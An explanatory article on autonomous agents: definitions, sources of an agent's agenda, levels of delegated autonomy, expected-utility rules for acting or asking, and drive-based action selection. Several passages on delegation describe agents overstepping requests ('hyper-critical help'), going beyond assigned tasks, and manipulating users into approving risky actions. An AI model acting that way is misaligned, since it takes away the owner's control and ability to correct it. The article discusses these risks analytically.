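# Autonomous agents with their own agenda: how drives and programmed goals produce independent behaviour in software and robots

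## What an autonomous agent is and where its agenda comes from

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time to pursue its own agenda. Its actions affect what it senses later. Animals, some robots and some computer programs fit this description. The term became common in computer science in the 1990s, when programmers started to write software that kept running on a network and carried out tasks for people. It is common again because developers now connect language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text) to mailboxes, browsers and file systems.

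An agent's agenda is whatever inside it determines what it tries to achieve next. This may be hunger in an animal, a target an engineer wrote into a robot, or a standing instruction in a program that answers mail. Anyone who builds or buys such a system has reason to ask where its agenda came from, because a system that selects its own actions can do things nobody asked for.

### The definition and its parts

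Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten existing definitions of "agent". They suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs had too. They define an autonomous agent as a system situated in an environment and part of it. The system senses the environment and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later.

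A situated system is an agent with respect to a particular environment, meaning the surroundings it can sense or change, such as a room, a file system or a mailbox. Under this definition, a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent when someone turns off the lights. The agent is also part of its environment, so a robot on the floor can get in people's way.

An agent senses only part of its environment. Franklin and Graesser describe the environment's state as a long list of values, of which a sensor returns a few. Some sensing is passive, like most human hearing, and some requires an action first. Their example of active sensing is Sumpy, a program that tidies a Unix file system and must issue a command to find out which files are in a directory. An agent can also sense its own state, as when a robot reads its battery gauge.

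An action is a change that the agent produces in its environment. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, distinguishes actors, such as a carpenter driving a nail, from instruments, such as the hammer, which produce changes without acting. "Over time" means that the agent continues to sense and act for a while, whereas an ordinary program often computes one result and stops.

The last requirement is that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. This requires a fit between the agent and its surroundings, for which Franklin borrows the term "structural coupling". The sensors must detect the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's needs, and its actions must be able to change those parts. A robot that could detect dust but had no suction would fail the second condition, at least as a cleaner.

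The phrase "its own agenda" is the hardest to pin down. Franklin and Graesser test it on an imaginary agent whose only motive is to do what George says. The agent first consults George, then carries out his order. Both steps come from the agent's own motive, so they count the agent as autonomous, though they call it quite useless and place it on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. "Own" therefore means that the agenda operates within the agent, regardless of who put it there or who benefits from it.

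One could object that this sets too low a bar for owning an agenda, since any obedient machine might qualify. The best answer, if anything does answer the objection, is that the agent consults George unprompted. If George had to press a button before each step, the agenda would be his. The definition is still broad. It includes a thermostat, though it excludes a payroll program, and the researchers who proposed it expected it to fail in borderline cases.

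### Acting, and acting for somebody

In everyday English, an agent is either anything that acts or someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does for a seller. Franklin and Graesser found one or both of these uses behind all the definitions they had collected. They chose to define acting and leave permission aside, because anyone who acts for another person is also acting. An estate agent who cannot show a house or negotiate a price cannot do either for a client, even with a contract that allows it.

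*Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a 1996 technical paper from IBM, defines intelligent agents as software that performs operations "on behalf of a user or another program with some degree of autonomy" and uses some representation of the user's goals or desires. IBM measured "agency" by the autonomy and authority vested in the agent, and someone else has to grant that authority.

In *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as computational systems that live in a complex, changing environment, where they sense and act autonomously and so achieve the "goals or tasks for which they are designed". In her definition, an agent's purpose comes from its designer, and no user is mentioned. The difference between designer and user matters in practice for a household robot, because the manufacturer who designed it and the family who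 bought it may want different things from it. Franklin and Graesser require neither a designer nor a user, so their definition can include a bacterium.

Contemporaries disagreed on how these definitions relate. FIPA (1996), a body that set standards for agent software, listed a version of Maes's wording under "autonomous agents" and a version of IBM's under "intelligent agents", as two types among several. Franklin and Graesser instead treated IBM's agents as a task-specific subclass of the agents they defined. Their arrangement seems more useful for a machine such as a cleaning robot, which follows its own agenda while working for a household.

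Since then, definitions have more often described agents as acting for a user, but not all do. IBM's *The 2026 Guide to AI Agents* (2026) describes agents as performing tasks on behalf of a user or another system, while IBM's *What are AI agents?* leaves those words out. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying agents, reserves the term for software in which a language model keeps information from one interaction to the next, plans towards goals that a user specified, uses outside tools and can act without approval at each step. This definition excludes both bacteria and Sumpy.

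An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for. The owner and the user can be different. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised agent is that agent's user. A stranger who writes to a company's mail program to ask for an appointment has also made a request of it, but the company still owns the program.

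### A cleaning robot and a mail program

Franklin and Graesser recommend describing any agent by its environment, its sensing, its actions, its drives and how it selects actions. Two invented examples of ordinary systems illustrate this.

The first is a cleaning robot in a dusty room. Its environment contains furniture, a charging dock, and the robot's owners, a family with a dog who bring in new dust every day. A bumper detects contact with table legs, a sensor underneath measures passing dirt, a receiver picks up the dock's signal, and a gauge reads the battery. The robot can drive forward, turn, switch its suction on or off, and connect to the dock.

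The robot has a drive to keep its battery charged and a goal of cleaning the floor. A drive is an internal pressure to act that grows as some regulated quantity moves away from its set point, the value at which there is no pressure. For the battery, the set point is a full charge. At 90 per cent the pressure to recharge is faint, and at 10 per cent it ought to outweigh everything else. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent represents and tries to reach or maintain. The robot keeps a map of the room, marks the squares it has cleaned, and works towards a map with every square marked.

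The mail program belongs to the manager of a small translation bureau. Its environment is her mailbox, calendar and address book, and the people she corresponds with. It senses new messages, the contents of folders, free hours in the calendar, and bounce notices from addresses that no longer work. It can file, label, draft, send and delete messages, and enter appointments. Its goals are to have every message in the right folder and every enquiry answered within a day. A designer could also give it a drive, with the number of unanswered enquiries as the regulated quantity and zero as the set point.

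Franklin describes an early agent of this kind, Virtual Mattie, a clerical program of the 1990s whose only sense was incoming email. It corresponded with seminar organisers in English, sent out announcements and kept the mailing list up to date. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examines language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. They send email, manage files and execute commands on a computer for their owners. When the paper describes an agent as having "believed" or "refused" something, it means only the observable behaviour and what the agent reported about itself. Likewise, saying that the robot is "after a clean floor" describes what its mechanism steers towards and implies nothing about feelings.

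### The loop

Suppose the robot reads its sensors and finds a charge of 60 per cent, heavy dirt underneath and nothing against the bumper. Action selection, the process that determines what the agent does now, weighs the mild pressure to recharge against the unfinished map and selects driving forward with the suction on. A second later there is less dirt under the robot, the battery holds slightly less charge, and a chair leg is closer. When the robot reads its sensors again, the readings have changed, partly because of what it just did and partly because the dog has walked through.

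Franklin and Graesser put this in mathematical form. E(t) is the complete state of the environment at time t, and a rule T takes each state to the next, so that E(t+1) = T(E(t)). T combines the changes that the agent's actions make with all other changes. The agent receives only the part of E(t) that its sensors return. Because T includes the agent's actions, the agent senses their effects at the next step if they changed something its sensors can register.

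Many agents have another stage between sensing and selecting an action. *MA²P* (2026), a framework for agents that conduct persuasive conversations, describes a closed loop in which the agent perceives, updates an internal state, selects an action and receives feedback. The internal state is a summary of all inputs so far, written s_t = Enc(x_≤t), where x_≤t is everything perceived up to time t and Enc is the procedure that condenses it. The robot's map is such a summary. A robot without a map could bounce from wall to wall, reacting only to the current sensor reading, and Franklin and Graesser would still call it an agent.

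In IBM's worked example of a software loop, an agent looks after a program for reading internet newsgroups. When a timer signals half past the hour, the agent orders a refresh, because its rules require one every half hour. The refresh turns up a new article about Java security. The article's arrival is a new event that matches another rule, so the agent files the article in a newsgroup customised for the user. The agent would not have sensed the article without its own earlier action. Failures also re-enter the loop as events to which further rules may apply. If the mail program writes to a dead address, it senses the returned notice and can look for another address.

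A language model on its own has no such loop, since it produces a reply and stops. According to *AppCopilot* (2025), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, developers turn a passive conversational system into an agent by adding modules for planning, tool use, memory and role-playing around the model. The model supplies the reasoning, and the surrounding software carries out the actions and returns the results.

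### Four sources of an agenda

Franklin and Graesser identify two sources of an agent's agenda. Humans and animals act to satisfy evolved drives, while software agents pursue goals that another agent, usually a programmer, designed into them. Simulated creatures in artificial-life experiments may have either evolved drives or designed goals.

The contrast mixes who or what produced the agenda with what form it takes, and these can vary independently. The robot's pressure to recharge works much like hunger, but an engineer put it there. A year later, Franklin separated the two by giving every agent drives, built in by either evolution or a designer, and deriving its goals from them. He pictured a forest in which each tree has a drive as its root and branches into goals and subgoals, with the leaves making up the agent's agenda. The robot's need for charge would branch into the goal of sitting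 on the dock, then into the subgoals of finding the dock's signal and driving towards it.

Franklin uses "drive" loosely, for any built-in source of motivation. Virtual Mattie's "drive" to get seminar announcements out on time would count as a goal on the stricter meaning given above. He also observed that designers tend to wire drives into the mechanism without documenting them, and apparently without thinking of them as drives, so an agent's stated goals can leave out part of its agenda.

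Learning is a third source. Franklin and Graesser defined it as changing behaviour based on experience, and regarded it as an optional property of agents rather than a source of agendas. IBM's paper of the same year went somewhat further. An agent's goals could be set by a script or a set of rules, and a more sophisticated agent could adapt to the user's objectives as it observed them. One component would monitor events and rewrite the rules that another component followed. A mail program built this way might detect that the manager always answers one client within the hour and start to put that client's messages first, although nobody had specified that priority.

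Whether learning creates an agenda or only elaborates one depends on what steers the learning. In Franklin's account, an action becomes more likely when it has brought the agent closer to satisfying a drive, so everything the agent learns depends on a drive it already had. On that view, the mail program's new priority develops from an existing drive, though the priority may matter more than the drive to the manager who has to live with it.

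Language models added a fourth source, the combination of training and instructions. Training leaves a model with tendencies, such as complying with requests or refusing some of them, that no programmer wrote as separate rules. Instructions then direct those tendencies at a task. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes agents steered by prompts (the texts a model receives as input) that have several levels of authority. A system prompt, which sets out an agent's role and overall situation, takes precedence over what a user types. For the mail program, the system prompt might describe a secretary's job, and the manager might add that she takes no meetings on Fridays.

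An agent can also write part of its own agenda. According to the philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents have files that record their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Its main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program keeps a running record of each agent's experiences and feeds the important ones from each day to the language model, which generates a plan for the next day. What the agent tries to do each day therefore depends on text it produced the day before.

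A mail program that runs on instructions closely resembles the agent who obeys George. Training gives it a standing tendency to follow its instructions, and it consults them before it acts. By Franklin and Graesser's reasoning, the agenda is the program's own, even though the manager can change it by editing a paragraph of the instructions.

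## Deciding how much the agent may do without asking its owner

The manager of the translation bureau can forbid her mail program to send any messages, even if it has an agenda of its own. An owner who delegates a task hands it over with some authority to decide how to do it, and the manager chooses how much authority to give. She can let the program carry out steps that she has chosen, or let it choose the steps, when to begin, or even what to aim for.

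### What the owner hands over

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that the notion of autonomy should be based on kinds and levels of delegation. On this approach, an agent is independent of a particular person for a particular task. For example, the mail program can be free to choose where to file messages but have no freedom to delete them.

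Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), separate three kinds of autonomy by what the agent may decide. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out a plan that its owner has fully specified, as when the manager dictates a reply and names the recipient. With planning autonomy, the agent chooses its own plan for a goal someone else set. If the manager wants a client to have a quote by Thursday, the program may pursue subgoals she never mentioned, such as looking up the bureau's rates, asking the client for a word count and checking which translator is free. Goal autonomy lets the agent find its own goals. After a run of enquiries about Portuguese, a program with that freedom might start looking for a Portuguese translator. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave goal autonomy out of their detailed analysis, which concerns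 agents working on someone else's goals.

A task can be treated as an action paired with the result it should bring about. In closed delegation, the owner specifies the task completely. In open delegation, she gives only a result, or an action too abstract to carry out, and the agent fills in the rest. When she specifies only a result, she still delegates at least one action, possibly one she has never heard of. Even closed delegation leaves the agent some discretion, because it has to monitor and adjust its own actions. For example, a cleaning robot told to drive straight to its dock still has to steer around a dog in its way.

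Timing can be open as well. "Remind clients who are thirty days late" fixes the condition, whereas "remind late clients when it seems right" leaves the program to work out when the condition holds. Language-model agents often have less freedom here than they appear to have. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, points out that the harness commonly fixes the schedule, the objective and the stopping rule in advance. (A harness is the software around a language model that starts it, supplies tools and memory, and decides when it stops.)

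Owners can easily overlook the need to check whether the agent succeeded. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the owner keeps the check, gives it to the agent, gives it to a third party, or drops it. The agent's autonomy grows when the owner hands over the check or drops it. A manager who lets the mail program decide whether an enquiry counts as answered has given it considerable autonomy, even if she wrote every template it uses.

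Owners delegate openly partly because they have to. The manager can't fully specify at nine in the morning how to handle mail that will arrive by noon. But an agent that can solve problems and choose between plans is more likely to do something its owner didn't expect, even when it is trying to help. Suppose the manager asks for a meeting with a client on Tuesday at ten. The program might book it and also reserve a room, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call "overhelp". It might arrange a telephone call instead because the client will be travelling, which gets her the same result by another action ("critical help"). Or it might book nothing and send the client a reminder about an unpaid invoice, because it infers that this would serve her interests better ("hyper-critical help").

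Owners usually welcome such initiative, according to Falcone and Castelfranchi, but it can go wrong even when it is meant to help. The change may disrupt other parts of a plan that the agent can't see, the agent may be wrong about the result, or it may not have the authority to change the task. They therefore suggest that owners decide separately whether to trust an agent with each part of the job. The manager may trust the program to find a free hour but not to judge which client deserves one.

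### Two scales of independence

The best-known scale of independence comes from research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. It proposed ten levels, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The table paraphrases the later version and adds the mail program as an illustration.

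| Level | What the computer does | The mail program, when a client asks for a price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager reads and answers the message herself |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | It lists every reply she could send |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the two most suitable replies |
| 4 | Suggests one | It drafts a quote |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends the quote once she clicks "yes" |
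| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | It sends the quote in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the quote and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It sends the quote and reports it if she enquires |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It reports only the quotes it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends what it likes and takes no account of her |

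The largest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6. From level 6 on, the agent no longer has to wait for the manager's approval, so a message can go out while she is at lunch.

A system rarely has the same level of automation throughout. Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The mail program could fetch messages at level 10 but choose replies at level 4.

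Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from what the user does over a whole task, and name five roles. Their running example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same throughout, and change only the user's part:

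- **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. She might keep the data analysis for herself. She can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks her which literature to explore further. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to edit its output or take control.
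- **Approver.** The agent contacts her only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential. It asks for a password, or picks a format for the report and asks her to confirm it.
- **Observer.** She can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch. She has no other way to influence it.

The two scales match well in places, but each has steps that the other lacks. An approver works at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and an observer somewhere from level 7 upwards. The veto period at level 6 falls between these two roles. The observer role covers all of levels 7 to 10, which differ mainly in what the computer reports afterwards. That difference matters a great deal to a manager whose client calls about a quote. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no good place for the consultant, who supplies knowledge and preferences during the work as well as accepting or rejecting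 proposals. Their scale suits a single decision, such as whether to send a message, while the five roles suit a job that lasts an afternoon.

Later schemes borrow from both. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels and maps them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that an organisation builds for itself, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats a judgement from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That seems right only if "fully" is read strictly. A program that answers mail overnight would fit the observer level as written if its owner could only read its log or switch it off.

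*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a more contentious claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from ability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its designer makes it consult the user before every action, and a program that can only use a calculator can run unattended all day. The distinction is useful because the manager doesn't have to give a program more freedom just because it is better. It fits less well with the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds approvals, then advice, and then further help until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. But the help an agent needs depends heavily on its ability, so the test measures how much independence the agent could handle more than how much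 its designer gave it.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Neither scale determines what the mail program should do with a particular message, because a fixed level would treat a newsletter and a contract alike. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived a rule for individual cases from expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

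His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a message as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment. It learned this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the owner wants the action. If the agent acts, the outcome has one value when she wanted the action, u(act, wanted), and another when she didn't, u(act, unwanted). The expected utility of acting is

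EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted).

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, with the values of inaction in place of the values of action. Both expected utilities are straight lines when plotted against p, and they cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. The agent should act only when p is above this threshold.

For the mail program, suppose a right action is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the action is right, then EU(act) = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is above zero when p is greater than 0.75. If the program can't ask, it should send a reply only when it estimates a more than 75 per cent chance that the manager would want it sent.

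Asking is a third option. Suppose a question reduces utility by 0.2 because it interrupts the manager, and she always answers correctly. If she wants the action, the program asks and then acts, for a total of 0.8. If she doesn't, the total is −0.2. So EU(ask) = 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p) = p − 0.2, which beats doing nothing when p is above 0.20. Acting without asking beats asking when 4p − 3 is greater than p − 0.2, which happens when p is above 2.8/3, or about 0.93. The program should therefore leave the message alone when p is below 0.20, ask when it is between 0.20 and about 0.93, and act without asking above that.

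The upper limit is 1 − c/L, where c is the loss from asking a question and L is the loss from a wrong action. Acting without asking avoids c but risks L with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice only when (1 − p) × L is smaller than c. If L is 99, because the message would commit the bureau to a contract, the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.2/99, or about 0.998. The lower limit stays at 0.20, since the loss from asking is the same whatever the question is about. If L is 3, the two limits meet when c reaches 0.75. Beyond that, asking is not worthwhile, and the program should go back to the single threshold.

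The values change with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut could also give partial help. If it could identify the week of a meeting but not the hour, it showed the user that week and left the rest to her. It could delay its offer too, because users took longer to be ready for help after a long message.

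Pattie Maes's mail agent had used a similar arrangement without the calculation. According to MIT News, the agent, called Maxims, worked with the mail program Eudora and could prioritise messages by sender. Agents of this kind watched what the user did and automated the patterns they found. In *Agents that reduce work and information overload* (1994), the user set two confidence thresholds, "tell-me" and "do-it". If the agent's confidence was above "do-it", it acted and left a record for the user to inspect. Between the two thresholds, it made a suggestion and waited. Below "tell-me", it did nothing.

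The two thresholds divide the scale of confidence the same way the calculation does, but the user picks them by feel. Horvitz allowed that too, and pointed out that thresholds set directly imply a set of utilities, whether or not anyone has thought about them. Those utilities can therefore be calculated from the thresholds. A manager who sets "tell-me" at 0.3 and "do-it" at 0.9 is behaving as though a question lost 0.3 units of utility and a mistake lost 3. That may be about right for filing newsletters, but the same thresholds are probably too low for sending contracts.

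All of this depends on how accurate p is. If the program reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time, it will send replies that it should have asked about. The problem is worse at a limit of 0.998, because telling 0.998 from 0.99 takes a great many past cases, which a small bureau doesn't have. For rare and expensive actions, requiring the program to always ask is probably safer than relying on any estimate.

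### How much independence people grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, a company that sells agents, is the largest published measurement of what owners allow. It drew on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, meaning single uses of a tool such as running code or sending a message, by software that customers had built on Anthropic's language model, Claude. It also used interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. Claude classified the material because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

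In Claude Code, people mostly let the agent work on its own for short periods. The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that ability alone doesn't explain the rise and that existing models could handle more independence than people give them. Growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product would all produce the same curve.

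People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show whether the interruptions caught the mistakes that mattered. Experienced users may also take on harder work, and the product requires manual approval until someone changes the setting.

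Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Requests for missing passwords or access made up 12 per cent, and requests for approval or confirmation 11 per cent. Of the five roles, people therefore acted as consultants more often than as approvers.

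Among the tool calls from customers' software, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower. In the sample, 0.8 per cent of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, so the share for the mail program would be far higher. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result before they use it.

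A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

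That is close to what Falcone and Castelfranchi call open delegation, since the owner decides the goal and much of the plan, and the agent works out how to carry it out. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when people kept control of execution and about 16 when it controlled the planning. It took about 12 actions per instruction from people who knew the subject, compared with 5 for novices. Both studies cover one company's customers, and the June study leaves out sessions that ran without a person present, where the agents presumably had the most freedom.

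### The dispute over full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because, as Anthropic summarises their argument, risk grows with autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives several ways this could happen. Small errors accumulate over many steps when nobody corrects them. An agent that stores its user's passwords gives attackers more to target. When something goes wrong, it is harder to establish who was accountable. As the arithmetic on the previous pages showed, an agent that never asks will also act in cases where asking would have lost 0.2 but prevented a loss of 99.

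Feng and colleagues expect the risks of full autonomy to outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they don't accept a complete ban. They allow that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, or where human involvement makes the results worse, for instance because the material is too complex for people to follow.

The usual alternative is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but people are bad at this. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation left operators with a very high level of responsibility and "very little to do". Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and about an agent with its own objectives gradually persuading such a user to approve risky actions. Anthropic concludes from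 its data that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't invalidate its argument.

Asking is less useful when the owner approves proposals carelessly. The calculation for the mail program assumed that the manager always answers correctly. If she approved everything, asking would only delay the action. If she approves half of the wrong proposals without reading them, and the loss is 3, asking is the best choice only when the program's confidence is between 0.68 and about 0.87, instead of between 0.20 and 0.93. With a loss of 99, the program shouldn't ask unless its confidence is above 0.984, because asking is otherwise too likely to lead to a serious mistake.

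The reply therefore defeats the case for requiring approval for every action, but it weakens the case against full autonomy much less. Mitchell's side objects to agents that nobody can correct, and a person who watches and can step in can still correct the agent. The sensible arrangement for the bureau is probably to let the program file and label freely, give the manager ten minutes to stop routine replies, and require her approval for contracts and deletions, which are few enough for her to read properly.

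Such limits work better outside the agent than in its instructions. An agent can't always tell which of its actions are consequential, and some agents have gone beyond the task their owners gave them. Feng and colleagues leave the first problem open. Shkolnikov proposes letting an agent's adaptive part change what it attempts, but requiring separate authorisation before an attempt goes through. For the manager, this would mean a mail server that can't delete anything without her password, whatever the program has concluded about her wishes.

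She also has a legal reason to care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong fare information that its website's chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling came from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts. Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still use other defences, such as that the system didn't cause the harm. If a bureau's program quotes a client half the proper price, the bureau should expect the client to insist on that price, however much freedom the manager had given the program.

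## Building drives and choosing between them

An owner's limits rule out some actions, but the agent still has to choose among the rest. A cleaning robot may be allowed to vacuum and to recharge at any hour, but it can't do both at once. One way to make it choose, copied from animals, is to give it several drives and have it select an action based on how strong each one is.

### From a gauge to a pressure

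To build a drive, a designer first picks the quantity to regulate. The agent must be able to sense this quantity and change it by acting. For the robot, battery charge and dust on the floor both qualify. The family's satisfaction would be closer to what they paid for, but the robot has no sensor for it, so the designer has to use dust as a proxy.

Each quantity then needs a set point, here 100 for charge and 0 for dust. The deviation is the gap between the reading and the set point, and the last step turns this deviation into pressure to act. The simplest rule sets the pressure equal to the deviation, so a charge of 90 produces a pressure of 10 and a charge of 10 produces a pressure of 90. A second rule squares the deviation and divides by 100, which gives pressures of 1 and 81. This lets the robot ignore a nearly full battery but still makes a nearly empty one urgent.

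The quantity a drive measures can matter more than the curve. If the mail program counts unanswered enquiries, ten messages that arrived ten minutes ago produce ten times the pressure of one that has waited since yesterday. If it adds up waiting time, the ten new messages total less than 2 hours and the old one 20 or more. The manager of the translation bureau would probably prefer the second version.

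Some needs have no internal measure. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, built a simulated animal whose drive to flee depended on how close a predator was and how sure the animal was that it had seen one. A clearly perceived predator less than three squares away produced a drive of 0.99, whereas thirst could never exceed 0.95, so even an animal dying of thirst would flee. The designer has to supply these numbers, which in effect rank the animal's needs. Tyrrell set them by hand and improved them by trial and error.

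The idea of a drive comes mainly from two theories. In the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 theory, as summarised in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023), a bodily need creates a drive that energises behaviour without directing it, and the animal learns whatever behaviour reduces the drive. In 1950, Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour in the wild, compared the urge to act to water that fills a reservoir and presses on a valve until the valve opens and the animal acts.

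William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, put something like a drive into a robot as early as 1948. His "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, each had a shell, three wheels, a light sensor, a touch contact, two motors and a circuit of two valves. A tortoise drove towards moderate light and swerved away from very bright light. Its hutch, where it could recharge, had a bright lamp inside. While the battery was full, the lamp drew the tortoise from across the room but repelled it at the door. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, the lamp no longer registered as too bright, and the tortoise drove in. Walter had built the need for charge into the way the machine responded to light, and nothing in the circuit stored a set point or compared one need with another. This makes the tortoise a good early example of the undocumented drives that Franklin later described.

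### Reward as a fall in drive

A drive tells the robot that something is wrong but not which action will put it right. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supplied the missing step by connecting drives to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring reward. They treat the agent's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. The drive is the distance from that point to the set points:

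D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are numbers that shape the curve. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With m and n both equal to 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. (The paper says that m = n = 1 gives this distance, but those values give the plain sum of the deviations.)

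Suppose the robot's charge is 40 and the dust level is 30. The deviations are 60 and 30, so the drive is √(60² + 30²) = 67.1. Charging by 30 points would reduce the drive to √(30² + 30²) = 42.4, for a reward of 24.7. A round of cleaning would remove 20 points of dust but use 10 points of charge, leaving deviations of 70 and 10. The drive would rise to √(70² + 10²) = 70.7, for a reward of −3.6, because the lost charge outweighs the removed dust.

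At charge 90 and dust 60, the same calculation makes cleaning the better choice. The drive is √(10² + 60²) = 60.8. Cleaning lowers it to √(20² + 40²) = 44.7, a reduction of 16.1, while topping up the last 10 points of charge lowers it by only 0.8. The robot's choice depends on how far it is from both set points, so nobody had to write a rule such as "recharge below 50".

When only one quantity is off, straight-line distance has the weakness that the reward for an improvement doesn't depend on the size of the deficit. With a spotless floor, gaining ten points of charge earns a reward of 10 whether the battery starts at 40 or at 90. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer n greater than m, and m greater than 1. With n = 4, m = 2 and the same spotless floor, the drive is the square of the deviation, so going from 40 to 50 earns 1,100 and going from 90 to 100 earns 100. Values in this range also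 reproduce several findings about animals: a bigger portion is more rewarding, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, a second unmet need lowers the value of satisfying the first, and animals prefer a certain meal to a gamble with the same average.

A robot that learns from these rewards has to discount later ones, meaning that it counts them for less. Without discounting, the penalty for a rise in the drive cancels the reward for an equal fall later, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and ends. Letting the battery sink from 80 to 5 and then restoring it to 80 would score as well as staying near 80 all day. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, raising the drive by 10 loses 10 now, and undoing the rise a step later earns back only 9. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the total discounted deviation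 lowest.

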